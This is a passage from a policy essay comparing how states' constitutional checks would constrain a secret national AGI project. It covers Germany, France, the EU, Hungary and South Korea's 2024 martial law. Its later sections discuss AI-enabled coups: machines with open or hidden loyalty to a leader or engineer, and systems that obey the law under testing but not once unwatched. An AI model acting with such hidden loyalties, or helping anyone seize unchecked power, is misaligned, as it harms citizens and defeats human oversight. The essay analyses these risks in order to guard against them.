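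The raw figures support his view. A 1993 study by Alfred Stepan and Cindy Skach covered 53 countries outside the rich world that had been democracies for at least a year between 1973 and 1989. Of those with parliamentary systems, 61 per cent stayed democratic for ten years in a row, against 20 per cent of those with presidential systems. José Antonio Cheibub's figures for the decades after 1946 show that about 4 per cent of presidential democracies broke down in an average year, compared with less than 2 per cent of parliamentary ones.

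In *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007), Cheibub argued that presidential government is probably not the reason presidential democracies are more fragile than parliamentary ones. Presidential democracies more often follow military dictatorships, especially in Latin America, and democracies that follow military rule tend to be fragile whatever their constitution. Once he took this history into account, the difference largely disappeared. Wealth and location also complicate the comparison, because many of the most stable parliamentary systems are in rich European countries.

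Both sides of this debate mostly count coups together with takeovers by elected leaders, but the takeovers matter more for AGI. Milan Svolik separated the two in *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015) and found that coups become much rarer as a democracy ages, while the risk of a takeover by an elected leader does not fall in the same way. Britain's long history as a democracy is therefore stronger evidence against a military coup than against a takeover by a prime minister. Ko Maeda, who made a similar distinction in 2010, found that elected leaders ended democracy more often in presidential systems than in parliamentary ones. This gives Linz's view some support on takeovers by elected leaders, but the cases are few and none of the leaders had AI that could replace their officials.

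A parliamentary majority can also help a leader take over. In June 1975 Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency in India and jailed much of the opposition. Her majority in parliament then postponed the election due in 1976. She held it in March 1977 and lost. She had apparently gone ahead because she expected to win, and an AGI might have given her a more accurate forecast.

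## Germany, France and the limits of EU law

Most EU states have parliamentary governments, but few of their parliaments are sovereign in the British way. Under what lawyers call constitutional supremacy, a German, Italian or Polish statute has to comply with a written constitution, and a constitutional court can annul it if it does not. The Netherlands comes closest to the British rule, because Article 120 of its constitution forbids judges to test acts of parliament against the constitution. Dutch judges can still refuse to apply an act that breaches a treaty. Since 1978 the EU's Court of Justice has also required judges in every member state to set aside national statutes that conflict with EU law.

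Judges can annul statutes in both Germany and France, but to start a secret AGI project, a French president would need the agreement of far fewer people than a German chancellor would.

### Which German checks would reach a data centre?

The German government would not need a new law to hire researchers and buy chips within an approved budget. But a project big enough to build AGI would probably need one, because German constitutional doctrine requires parliament itself to decide questions that seriously affect basic rights.

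The leading case concerned a plutonium-fuelled reactor at Kalkar. In August 1978 the Constitutional Court held that parliament had to make the basic decision about such a technology. The court found that parliament had already done so in the Atomic Energy Act, and let the work continue. The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia was a bigger obstacle. It withheld the operating licence for the finished reactor, and in 1991 the federal government abandoned the project, which had cost about 7 billion marks.

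Opponents of an AGI project could make the same argument, and Germany has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AGI. But secrecy would weaken their position, because a state government is unlikely to object to a laboratory it believes is an ordinary data centre.

The Constitutional Court can also rule only if someone brings a case. A state government or a quarter of the Bundestag, the elected chamber (158 of its 630 members), can ask the court to review any federal statute. In the February 2025 election, the far-right AfD won 152 seats and the Greens and the Left won 149 between them, so neither side of the opposition could request a review alone. Forcing a committee of inquiry also takes a quarter of the members. But any parliamentary group can sue the government for bypassing the Bundestag's rights, whereas individual members of the US Congress usually can't sue on behalf of Congress.

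The court can block government spending. In November 2023, after 197 opposition members of parliament sued, it annulled a budget law that had moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The government had to abandon planned spending, and the coalition collapsed a year later in an argument about the budget. However, the ruling came more than a year and a half after the members sued.

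In March 2025 parliament made defence projects much easier to fund by exempting defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP from the constitutional limit on borrowing. The exemption also covers the intelligence services and the protection of computer systems. A chancellor who wanted to borrow heavily for AGI would have a good reason to call it defence, but doing so would bring in other inspectors. The Bundestag's budget committee has long examined defence contracts worth more than €25 million, and a small group of its members approves the intelligence budgets in secret. The federal audit office, whose members are as independent as judges, can examine both. Keeping a German project as secret as Attlee kept the British bomb would require many people outside the government to stay silent. A civilian project would avoid scrutiny by the defence specialists but would have to fit within the borrowing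 limit.

The Bundestag has stricter control over the army than parliament has in Britain or France, but that control would not cover an AGI project. In July 1994 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the Bundestag's consent to send soldiers into armed operations abroad. An act of 2005 lets members approve or reject each mission and recall the troops later. In an emergency they vote after the mission has begun. Training a model in Bavaria is not a deployment, and lawyers disagree about whether a cyber-attack launched from a German base would be one.

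The Bundestag can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote, with a majority of all its members. It has tried twice. In 1972 Willy Brandt survived by two votes, after the East German secret police bribed at least one opposition member to save him, and in 1982 Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt. The rule would also apply to a chancellor running a secret AGI project, but it favours the incumbent when the opposition is divided. The AfD, the Greens and the Left, for example, might all want to remove a chancellor but fail to agree on a successor.

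Germany's most unusual protection is Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, which prevents any majority from amending certain principles, including human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the existence of the federal states. The article is a response to March 1933, when the Reichstag gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws by itself, with the two-thirds majority that the constitution required. Article 79(3) would make it very hard to legalise unchecked rule after a government had built AGI, though it would not stop the government from building it.

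But the court has read the article narrowly. In December 1970 it upheld an amendment that let a body chosen by parliament replace the courts in reviewing secret surveillance, although three of the eight judges thought this breached the unamendable core. The court has never struck down an amendment for breaching that core. The judges who extended privacy rights to foreigners abroad in 2020 were much bolder, so the outcome of a challenge would depend heavily on who sat on the court.

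### What a French president can do alone

France began its atomic bomb under the Fourth Republic, a parliamentary system in which governments rarely lasted a year. On 26 December 1954 the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, held a secret meeting about nuclear weapons. He later denied deciding to build any, but within days the atomic energy commission had a weapons unit with a deliberately dull name, the Office of General Studies. In April 1958 Félix Gaillard signed the order for a first test, which took place in the Algerian desert in February 1960.

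France had five prime ministers between the meeting and the order. The Assembly defeated all five, but never over the bomb, and the secret project continued through every change of leader, as it did in Britain.

Charles de Gaulle's 1958 constitution gave such projects in France a stronger backer, the president, who commands the armed forces and chairs the secret councils on defence. Politicians call defence and foreign policy the president's "reserved domain", though the constitution doesn't use the phrase. Article 21 makes the prime minister responsible for national defence, so a president whose opponents controlled the National Assembly would have to share power. At other times, the prime minister usually owes the job to the president.

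A president could take over a French laboratory quickly. A 2023 military planning law lets the government requisition people, property and services by decree if it sees a present or foreseeable threat to essential national activities. The government must pay compensation but does not need a vote in parliament. Mistral would be the obvious target, and it already works with the armed forces ministry, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres*.

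The government would have to involve parliament in funding the project, but would not necessarily need its approval. Under Article 49.3 the government can declare a bill adopted without a vote unless an absolute majority of the Assembly passes a motion of no confidence. De Gaulle's government used this in autumn 1960 to fund the aircraft and missiles that would carry the bomb. Opponents forced three motions of no confidence, each of which fell at least 60 votes short, and the plan became law without the Assembly ever voting for it. Since 2008 a government can use Article 49.3 on only one ordinary bill per session, but still on every budget.

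Article 16 of the French constitution lets the president take whatever measures he thinks necessary in a grave crisis. De Gaulle invoked it on 23 April 1961, after four generals had seized Algiers. Their revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September. The Conseil d'État held in 1962 that it could not review his decision to invoke the article. A 2008 amendment lets 60 members of either chamber ask the Constitutional Council, after 30 days, whether the emergency still exists. The Council must publish an opinion, but the president can ignore it, and 30 days is a long time if an AGI project is close to success.

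Article 35 of the French constitution, which governs military action abroad, involves parliament even later. The government must inform parliament within three days of the start of an intervention and needs its approval only after four months. French troops went into Mali on 11 January 2013, and the National Assembly approved extending the intervention on 22 April, by 342 votes to none. As in Germany, the rule does not apply to a laboratory at home.

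French members of parliament would struggle to inspect a secret project. The Constitutional Council ruled in 2001 that parliament may not intervene in ongoing intelligence operations. Judges cannot declassify defence secrets themselves. They have to ask the minister, who takes advice from an independent commission but makes the decision.

The Council is less insulated from politics than the German court. The president and the heads of the two chambers choose its nine members. When Emmanuel Macron nominated his ally Richard Ferrand to lead it in February 2025, parliamentary committees came within one vote of blocking the appointment.

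The Assembly can bring down a prime minister, but removing a president requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber, then another two-thirds vote by parliament sitting as a special court. No French president has lost office this way.

Parliament has been unusually strong since the election of July 2024, when no bloc came close to the 289 of 577 seats needed for a majority. The left won about 180, Macron's allies about 160, and the far-right National Rally and its partners about 140. In December 2024, 331 members voted out Michel Barnier after he used Article 49.3 on the social security budget, and François Bayrou lost a confidence vote nine months later. With so little support in the Assembly, a prime minister who used Article 49.3 to fund a large AGI project would risk bringing down the government.

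That could change after France elects a new president in April 2027. Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term. His successor can dissolve the Assembly, and new presidents have often won a majority there soon after taking office. If that happened again, one person could control the presidency, the government and the Assembly by the summer of 2027.

### Where EU law stops

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and report incidents, but a state-run project could avoid most of the Act. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. If a government also offered its system to hospitals, that use would fall under the Act. Another provision exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

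The AI Act's exclusion for national security reflects Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Commission could propose to narrow the exclusion, but it could not take over responsibility for national security without a treaty change, which every member state would have to ratify.

In October 2020 the Court of Justice held that governments cannot avoid EU privacy rules by invoking national security when they make private telecoms companies keep or hand over customers' data. By that reasoning, EU law would probably cover an order forcing Mistral to hand over its users' conversations, but not the training of a model in the defence ministry's own data centre.

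Even this limited control depends on national judges. The French government asked the Conseil d'État to disregard the 2020 ruling. The Conseil d'État refused in April 2021, but it let most of the data collection continue because it considered the threat to France serious enough to justify it.

### European plans for a frontier model

No EU institution is running a project openly aimed at AGI. For years, supporters of a joint European effort have called for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, where each member state has one vote. The Centre for Future Generations urges the Commission to adopt the idea in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, arguing that Europe lacks trustworthy AI of its own. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, applied the phrase to something rather different, a partnership to build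 very large computing centres called "gigafactories". She described it as "akin to a CERN for AI", Asset Finance Connect reported.

By early December 2026 the EU and its members had three main plans:

| Plan | What it offers | Who would control it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | Seven computing centres, with about €30 billion of investment | Public-private partnerships | Call for bids open since July 2026 |
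| EUROPA | An open model with more than 400 billion parameters, in 24 languages | A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn | Chosen by the Commission in June 2026 |
| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | A non-profit research laboratory with over €1 billion in resources | A company owned by a consortium of states | Launched on 2 December 2026, with operations due in 2027 |

The gigafactories would provide computing power rather than a European model. The Commission opened the competition for them on 30 July, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). In The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, von der Leyen says the Commission is still raising the €30 billion.

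EUROPA is the only one of the three that came out of a contest to build a frontier model. Virkkunen promised such contests in October 2025, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) quotes her as saying that EUROPA shows Europe "can match the best". Its resources make that doubtful. Clubic reports that Domyn's consortium gets up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of the EU's public supercomputers for one year and has 5,760 advanced chips of its own. *Sovereign Compute*, by aicentral, points out that the Commission chose a single winner and has no fallback if that winner fails. Since anyone will be able to download the finished model, no government could gain leverage over the others by controlling it.

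EFAI looks more like a joint project. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) names its founders as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, working with the Commission. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the states plan to pool computing time through a consortium, which would be the laboratory's shareholder. The laboratory would hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time between them. Under EU rules for such consortia, member states hold most of the votes, so control would lie mainly with national governments, and the European Parliament would have no vote.

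The founders are considering a contribution of 100 million processor-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 graphics processors running continuously. Mistral's new data centre near Paris has 13,800, according to aicentral. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. One of the two named partners, AMD, is an American chip maker, so a project meant to make Europe independent would still rely partly on a company subject to US law. The laboratory also plans to work on models of the physical world and tools for science, which may prove important but is not a race for AGI.

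Some advisers doubt that Europe should enter that race. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by an independent group of experts, concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign frontier AI because a successful European project would cost so much. The Commission's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, also favours applying AI in manufacturing and science over chasing the largest models. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which would gain from an industry-focused strategy, but the figures in his report support his view. It counts 59 leading models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe, including Britain, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*.

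At the Paris summit where EFAI began, Macron said Europeans could win the race. HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA* reports that Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML promised at the summit to build European computing capacity for advanced models. It also reports that the Commission is preparing a fund that could buy shares in AI companies. EU leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. For now, a European government that wanted a secret AGI project would have to run it nationally, where EU law is weakest.

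### How Hungary's government captured its own checks

A constitutional court offers little protection if one party can rewrite the constitution. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and its ally won 53 per cent of the vote in Hungary and 263 of the 386 seats, just over two-thirds. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and a two-thirds vote there was enough to amend the constitution. An earlier parliament had tried to stop any party from writing a new constitution alone by requiring a four-fifths vote on the drafting rules. Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to repeal that requirement.

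In July 2010 Fidesz changed how parliament nominated Constitutional Court judges so that it no longer needed the opposition's agreement. The court annulled a retroactive tax that October, and within weeks parliament removed the court's power to review most budget and tax laws. In 2011 Fidesz enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and passed a new constitution without the opposition's support. In 2013 it wrote into the constitution several measures that the court had struck down. In 2014 it kept its two-thirds majority with 45 per cent of the vote, under electoral rules it had designed. Orbán did not need soldiers, or an emergency like the one Indira Gandhi declared, to do this.

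A German party would find this much harder. To amend the Basic Law, it would need two-thirds of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit, and it still could not change the principles protected by Article 79(3). In December 2024 parliament also wrote the Constitutional Court's 16 seats and single 12-year terms into the Basic Law, partly because of what had happened in Hungary and Poland. But the two-thirds vote required to elect judges is still set by an ordinary statute, which a simple majority could change.

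France's constitutional checks are weaker than Germany's. In 1962 de Gaulle bypassed parliament and amended the constitution by referendum, and the Constitutional Council ruled that it had no power to review a law the people had approved.

The EU was slow to respond to Orbán. Its treaty allows the other governments to suspend a member's voting rights, but only after they unanimously find a serious and persistent breach of EU values. The European Parliament started the procedure in September 2018, but the governments never voted on whether there was such a breach. Withholding money put more pressure on him. In December 2022 the governments froze €6.3 billion, and the Commission held back billions more. A year later the Commission released about €10 billion after Hungary changed some laws on its courts. It did so the day before a summit at which the other leaders needed Orbán not to block membership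 talks with Ukraine.

EU institutions had even less influence over secret surveillance. In 2021 reporters revealed that Hungarian journalists' phones had been targeted with Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program, and a senior Fidesz politician later confirmed that the interior ministry had bought it. Hungarian law let the justice minister approve such surveillance without a judge. The European Parliament held an inquiry, but it could not punish anyone or compel ministers to testify. Parliament would find a secret AGI project in a captured member state at least as hard to investigate.

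Hungarian voters removed Orbán from power on 12 April 2026, which the EU had been unable to do. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won more than two-thirds of the seats, helped by electoral rules that favour the largest party, and Orbán conceded the same night. Magyar had promised to limit prime ministers to two terms and to join the EU's public prosecutor's office. His majority allows him to put that limit in the constitution and to replace officials whom Orbán had appointed for long terms, which a narrower victory would not have done. It also means that a single party can again change the constitution on its own.

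## Do the checks survive when AI replaces officials and soldiers?

Viktor Orbán left office because he lost an election, and because Hungarian officials counted the votes and then went to work for the winner. Every domestic check relies on people like them. A guard has to open the cell when a judge orders a prisoner's release, and soldiers have to go back to barracks when a parliament votes to end an emergency. A leader's illegal order also fails if enough of the people who receive it refuse or stall. AGI could do the officials' work and control the drones and robots that might one day replace soldiers.

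### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like Amodei, they start from the fact that even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The report identifies three ways in which AI could change this:

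- Loyalty to a leader. Machines that replace soldiers or officials might obey the head of state even when an order is illegal. This could happen without a plot. In one scenario, an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first.
- Hidden loyalty. A secret loyalty in the government's AI would most likely serve the head of the project that built it.
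- Exclusive access. A few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for political strategy, propaganda or weapons design before anyone else could match them.

AI systems' open loyalty to a leader matters most for comparing states, because it removes the chance that an official or soldier will refuse an order. Hidden loyalty threatens leaders too, because a president or general secretary who had replaced his army with machines could lose power to the engineer in charge of the AGI project if the machines secretly obeyed that engineer.

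The report assumes AI far more capable than today's, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. No army has demonstrated machines that can clear a parliament building. But a leader wouldn't need to automate a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene. AI could also weaken this check before such robots exist, by replacing the lawyers, controllers and staff officers who handle orders as they pass down the chain of command.

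### Seoul, 3 and 4 December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of being "anti-state forces". The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demanded it, so he needed to prevent a vote.

The main times come from Won (2025), *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*; The Korea Times (2024); and Rising and Kim (2024), *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*. The last column is a guess at what would have happened if machines loyal to Yoon had replaced the officers and soldiers.

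| Time | What happened | With obedient machines |
|---|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on television | The same |
| 22:46 | A colonel refuses to let special forces helicopters cross Seoul, the first of his three refusals | The helicopters leave at once |
| 23:00 | A decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's, takes effect | The same |
| 23:40 | The helicopters reach the Assembly | They arrive about 40 minutes earlier |
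| About midnight | More than 150 members have reached the Assembly, some by climbing the fence | Fewer get in, perhaps too few |
| 00:24 | Soldiers break a window to enter, and staff block the corridors with furniture | The machines get past the furniture |
| 01:02 | Members vote 190 to 0 to lift martial law | Probably no vote |
| By about 02:00 | Soldiers are leaving | The machines stay until Yoon recalls them |
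| 04:27 | Yoon says he will accept the vote | He has much less reason to give in |

Colonel Kim Moon-sang held up the helicopters because the crews would not clearly explain the purpose of the flight, not to defy a coup. Won describes other refusals that were more deliberate. All seven legal officers at the military's counterintelligence command objected to seizing the election commission's servers. A legal adviser's warning kept one army corps from sending troops. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored a direct order from Yoon to help with arrests.

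Some of the evidence is disputed. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon told him by phone to drag out the people inside the Assembly. JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025) reports that Yoon denied it, but the Constitutional Court found that he had given the order. IANS's *South Korea* (2025) reports that another commander who had described a similar order withdrew his testimony in December 2025. Kwak also said he had not passed the order on, but Won writes that a lieutenant colonel received such an order and stalled.

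Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became a hero for telling his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. In August 2026 prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* explains that he had already sent soldiers towards the Assembly with batons, and that he did not immediately withdraw them when ordered to remove its members. An earlier prosecutor had decided his response was passive or amounted to refusal. His lawyers say he thought at first it was a drill.

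The soldiers and officers evidently held back for several reasons, including conscience, confusion and fear of prison. NPR's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024) reports that Kwak said anyone who dragged members out would naturally face legal consequences later. A machine has no career to protect and no fear of a trial. It might still hesitate over an unclear order, but its developers would probably treat that as a fault and fix it.

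Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?* argues that South Korea's National Assembly could not have voted to end President Yoon's martial law if the helicopters had come 40 minutes earlier, the troops had crossed the bridge and the special forces had quickly removed the members. It adds that generals tried to carry out most of Yoon's illegal orders, while field commanders did not. An automated army might replace its field commanders long before its generals, and so lose the kind of officers who did most to stop Yoon.

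### What the courts could do afterwards

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025 by eight votes to none. The judges said the Assembly had been able to vote only because of "public resistance and the passive execution of duties by the military and police" (translation in Korea Pro, *Full text*, 2025). In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. An appeal court will rule on that sentence on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

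Even these rulings needed people to enforce them. According to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*, Yoon's guards barricaded his residence when investigators came with a court warrant to arrest him in January 2025. The investigators returned 12 days later with a much larger police force, and most of the guards stood aside. Robots that obeyed only Yoon would have stayed at the barricades, and the police would have had to fight them or abandon the arrest.

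Machines might not have kept Yoon in power for long. On 4 December one of the country's two big union federations called an indefinite general strike until he resigned. He would still have needed civil servants, broadcasters and power workers to do their jobs, unless AI could do those as well. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* notes that the criminal court thought his plan was not very sophisticated. A very capable AI adviser could have improved the plan or advised him to drop it.

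### Refusal in a one-party state

Soldiers have also refused orders under communist rule. On 19 August 1991, a committee that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB announced that it had taken power. It had confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. Tanks entered Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from its parliament building. The plotters planned to storm it on the night of 20 August, but officers of the KGB's special forces would not attack, and several senior generals opposed the plan. Three protesters died in a clash with armoured vehicles that night. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day, and the coup collapsed.

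The Soviet Union was no longer a typical one-party state by then. The Communist Party had given up its legal monopoly on power in 1990, and Yeltsin had won an election two months before the coup, so officers who disobeyed the committee could obey him instead.

Chinese officers did not stop the crackdown in 1989. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army near Beijing, refused to lead his men against the protesters in the capital. The authorities replaced him, sent his army in without him, and imprisoned him for five years. A Chinese leader needs soldiers as much as a Korean president does, but he has been able to replace the ones who refuse.

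### Would the systems end up alike?

If machines replaced most officials and soldiers and obeyed only the head of government, a court ruling against an American president would have little more force than a complaint against Xi Jinping. Congress could impeach him, but nobody could force him out. Britain's Parliament has to renew the act that lets commanders punish soldiers for disobedience every year. Robots would not need that act, so Parliament would lose one of its oldest powers over the army.

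The main threat to Xi is a revolt by insiders, as it was for most of the dictators in Milan Svolik's count, and an obedient army of machines would let him dismiss every insider. An American president would escape more restraints than Xi, because he faces more to begin with, but both would end up with unchecked rule.

The two leaders would still face different obstacles in getting there, as they would in getting AGI. An American president would have to buy the machines from companies and deploy them while officers could still object. Judges' orders would still work during that period because people would still be carrying them out. Xi could decide whom the machines obey when he approved them. The American advantage would shrink if automation happened very fast, or if Congress approved everything the president asked for because of a war.

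Automation could also widen the differences between the systems. If American machines obeyed the law as the courts stated it, a judge's order would be harder to ignore than it is today. Machines guarding a president's house would not barricade it against a valid warrant. In China, machines that obeyed the law would still obey Xi, because the law puts him in charge of the army. So the systems would become alike only if democracies built machines that put the leader above the law. Democracies would have to make that choice while officers and officials can still refuse to go along.

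### Machines that refuse illegal orders

The most direct answer is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders, as a good officer would. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should serve their superiors only within the law, and refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), adds that governments should verify that agents will do this before giving them any power.

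Davidson said in a Future of Life Institute podcast that the systems should also report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Reporting and refusing are much safer than letting an AI system intervene, because an AI that arrested a president on its own judgment would itself be dangerous.

Deciding which orders are illegal is hard. Yoon had a constitutional power to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took 111 days to rule that he had misused it. An AI system could hardly have settled that question before midnight. But the order to drag elected members out of the legislature was much more clearly illegal, because the constitution gave them the right to vote on lifting martial law. Developers could start with a short list of acts that are almost never lawful, such as stopping a legislature from meeting or arresting judges over their rulings. Less clear orders could go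 to people in more than one branch of government.

South Koreans have not agreed on when a human soldier may refuse an order. Military law requires soldiers to obey official orders. In June 2026 the defence ministry was still considering a right to object to illegal orders, and opposition members feared that this would disrupt the chain of command, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders*. In May the National Assembly passed a law requiring soldiers to learn about the constitution, Asia Today reports. The same month, the conservative opposition blocked a stronger reform, a constitutional amendment that would have ended martial law automatically unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours (Reuters' *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*).

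Testing is another weak point. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts much of the legal idea but doubts that developers can ensure AI systems keep obeying the law. A system might obey the law during testing and break it once people stop watching, for example because it has a hidden loyalty.

Law-following AI would also restrain a government only as much as the law does. Germany could adopt it most credibly, because German soldiers must already refuse an order that would make them commit a crime, and no majority can abolish the core of the Basic Law. French law also forbids orders to break the law, but a president using emergency powers under Article 16 of the constitution could make a great deal lawful. In Britain, the AI would have to follow any law Parliament passed, even one passed over a weekend. American soldiers have a duty to obey only lawful orders,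 but this has become a partisan issue. When six Democratic members of Congress reminded them of it in a video in November 2025, Trump called it seditious behaviour "punishable by DEATH".

No state appears to have required law-following AI by late 2026. The nearest thing is a company policy, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even Anthropic. The document covers the company's general models but not all its specialised ones. A government can also look for a more accommodating supplier, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic rejected its demand for "any lawful use". That phrase leaves the department to decide what the law allows, though it sounds like a promise to obey the law.

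Forethought thinks such contract terms are useful because a government cannot change them by itself. A state-run project would lack this protection because the government would write the rules for its own models.

### AI for parliaments and courts

Forethought also wants governments to share strong AI widely, including with legislatures. A committee with its own AI could search a project's records for evidence that officials were hiding something, and a court could get independent technical advice quickly. Both would still need access to the project and its records.

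Congress could get its own AI most easily, because it controls its budget and can hire its own experts. The Bundestag could too, and Germany's opposition parties would benefit if each had separate access. In Britain and France, the government usually has more influence over what parliament can buy. China could give its legislature excellent AI and nothing would change, since the deputies do not use the powers they have.

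No legislature is known to have AI as capable as the best systems its government can use. The US House of Representatives began offering its staff Microsoft's Copilot, an AI office assistant, in September 2025. Copilot may help them read bills, but it is far from enough to audit a secret military model.

### Several suppliers

The case for keeping rival laboratories also applies to armies, which are less exposed to AI with hidden loyalties if they buy from several companies. The Pentagon took a step towards this in July 2025, when it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, though it has since excluded Anthropic. It wanted competition and good products, and protection against a coup was at most a side benefit.

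European governments have fewer AI suppliers at home and would have to include American ones, which could give the US government influence over their systems. China has plenty of capable AI companies, and Xi has a strong reason to make them check one another, since a system secretly loyal to a rival could bring him down. But using several suppliers doesn't limit Xi's own power when all their systems openly obey him.

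### Published rules for military AI

Governments have adopted more rules on military AI than in any other area. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Britain's defence ministry issued its own directive on dependable AI in November 2024, and France's military ethics committee has advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles for military AI, but the United States and China did not.

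These rules mostly aim to prevent accidents and unlawful killing in war. Requiring human control does little to prevent a coup if the person in control is staging it. Forethought proposes a rule that would help more. It would bar any one person from commanding enough military AI to seize power, and would require several officials or a judge to approve some orders.

Germany could easily write such a rule into law, because the Bundestag already has to approve armed missions abroad. An American president would probably argue that the rule took away his constitutional role as commander-in-chief. Congress would have a stronger legal case if it limited the rule to the use of machines inside the United States, where the Posse Comitatus Act already restricts the use of soldiers. It could refuse to pay for any robot built without the second lock, but would need to do so before the army had bought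 many of them.

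## How the choice changes with the winner

Each row of this table lists the people who hold the five powers in one state as of late 2026. Where practice differs from the law, the table follows practice.

| State | Who can start it? | Who funds it? | Who can inspect it? | Who can stop it? | Who can remove the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, probably under the Defense Production Act | The companies at first, later Congress | A few members of Congress | The courts, or Congress by refusing money or letting the Act lapse | The House and two-thirds of the Senate (no Senate has ever convicted), or voters in 2028 |
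| China | Xi, through a Party or military commission | State funds and military budgets under Xi's control | Party bodies that answer to Xi and his allies | Xi | The Central Committee on paper, insiders in revolt in practice |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister and a few colleagues | The Commons, which votes money in very large blocks | The Intelligence and Security Committee, if ministers give it the papers | MPs, or the courts until Parliament changes the law | The governing party's MPs, often within weeks |
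| Germany | The chancellor's government, probably with an act of parliament | The Bundestag | Bundestag committees and the federal audit office | The Bundestag, or the Constitutional Court if someone brings a case | A Bundestag majority that agrees on a successor |
| France | The president, with a friendly prime minister | Parliament, unless the government forces the budget through | Almost nobody outside the government | The National Assembly, by bringing down the government | Two-thirds of parliament (never yet done), or voters every five years |

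Germany has the strongest checks at the start of a project, and Britain is best able to remove a leader. All five states are weak on inspection, which weakens their other checks too. Even in Germany, a few members of the Bundestag would have to notice an AGI programme inside a secret defence budget and understand what it was.

The table's cells can't be added up into a score, because one strong check can make up for several weak ones. To choose between projects, a government needs to estimate r, the overall chance that a state's project would end in unchecked rule if it won. The table supports only a rough ranking, with China's r by far the highest, Germany's probably the lowest, and the other three in between.

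### When the winner is already known

Suppose everyone knew which state would win, and that a joint project could win in its place. The joint project would be safer only if its risk of unchecked rule, r_J, was lower than that state's risk, r. For illustration, a joint project with a 10 per cent risk would be far safer than a Chinese project at 80 per cent, and clearly safer than an American one at 20 per cent. But if Germany was going to win and its risk was 5 per cent, joining would be a mistake, because Germans would be giving a share of control to governments with weaker checks than their own.

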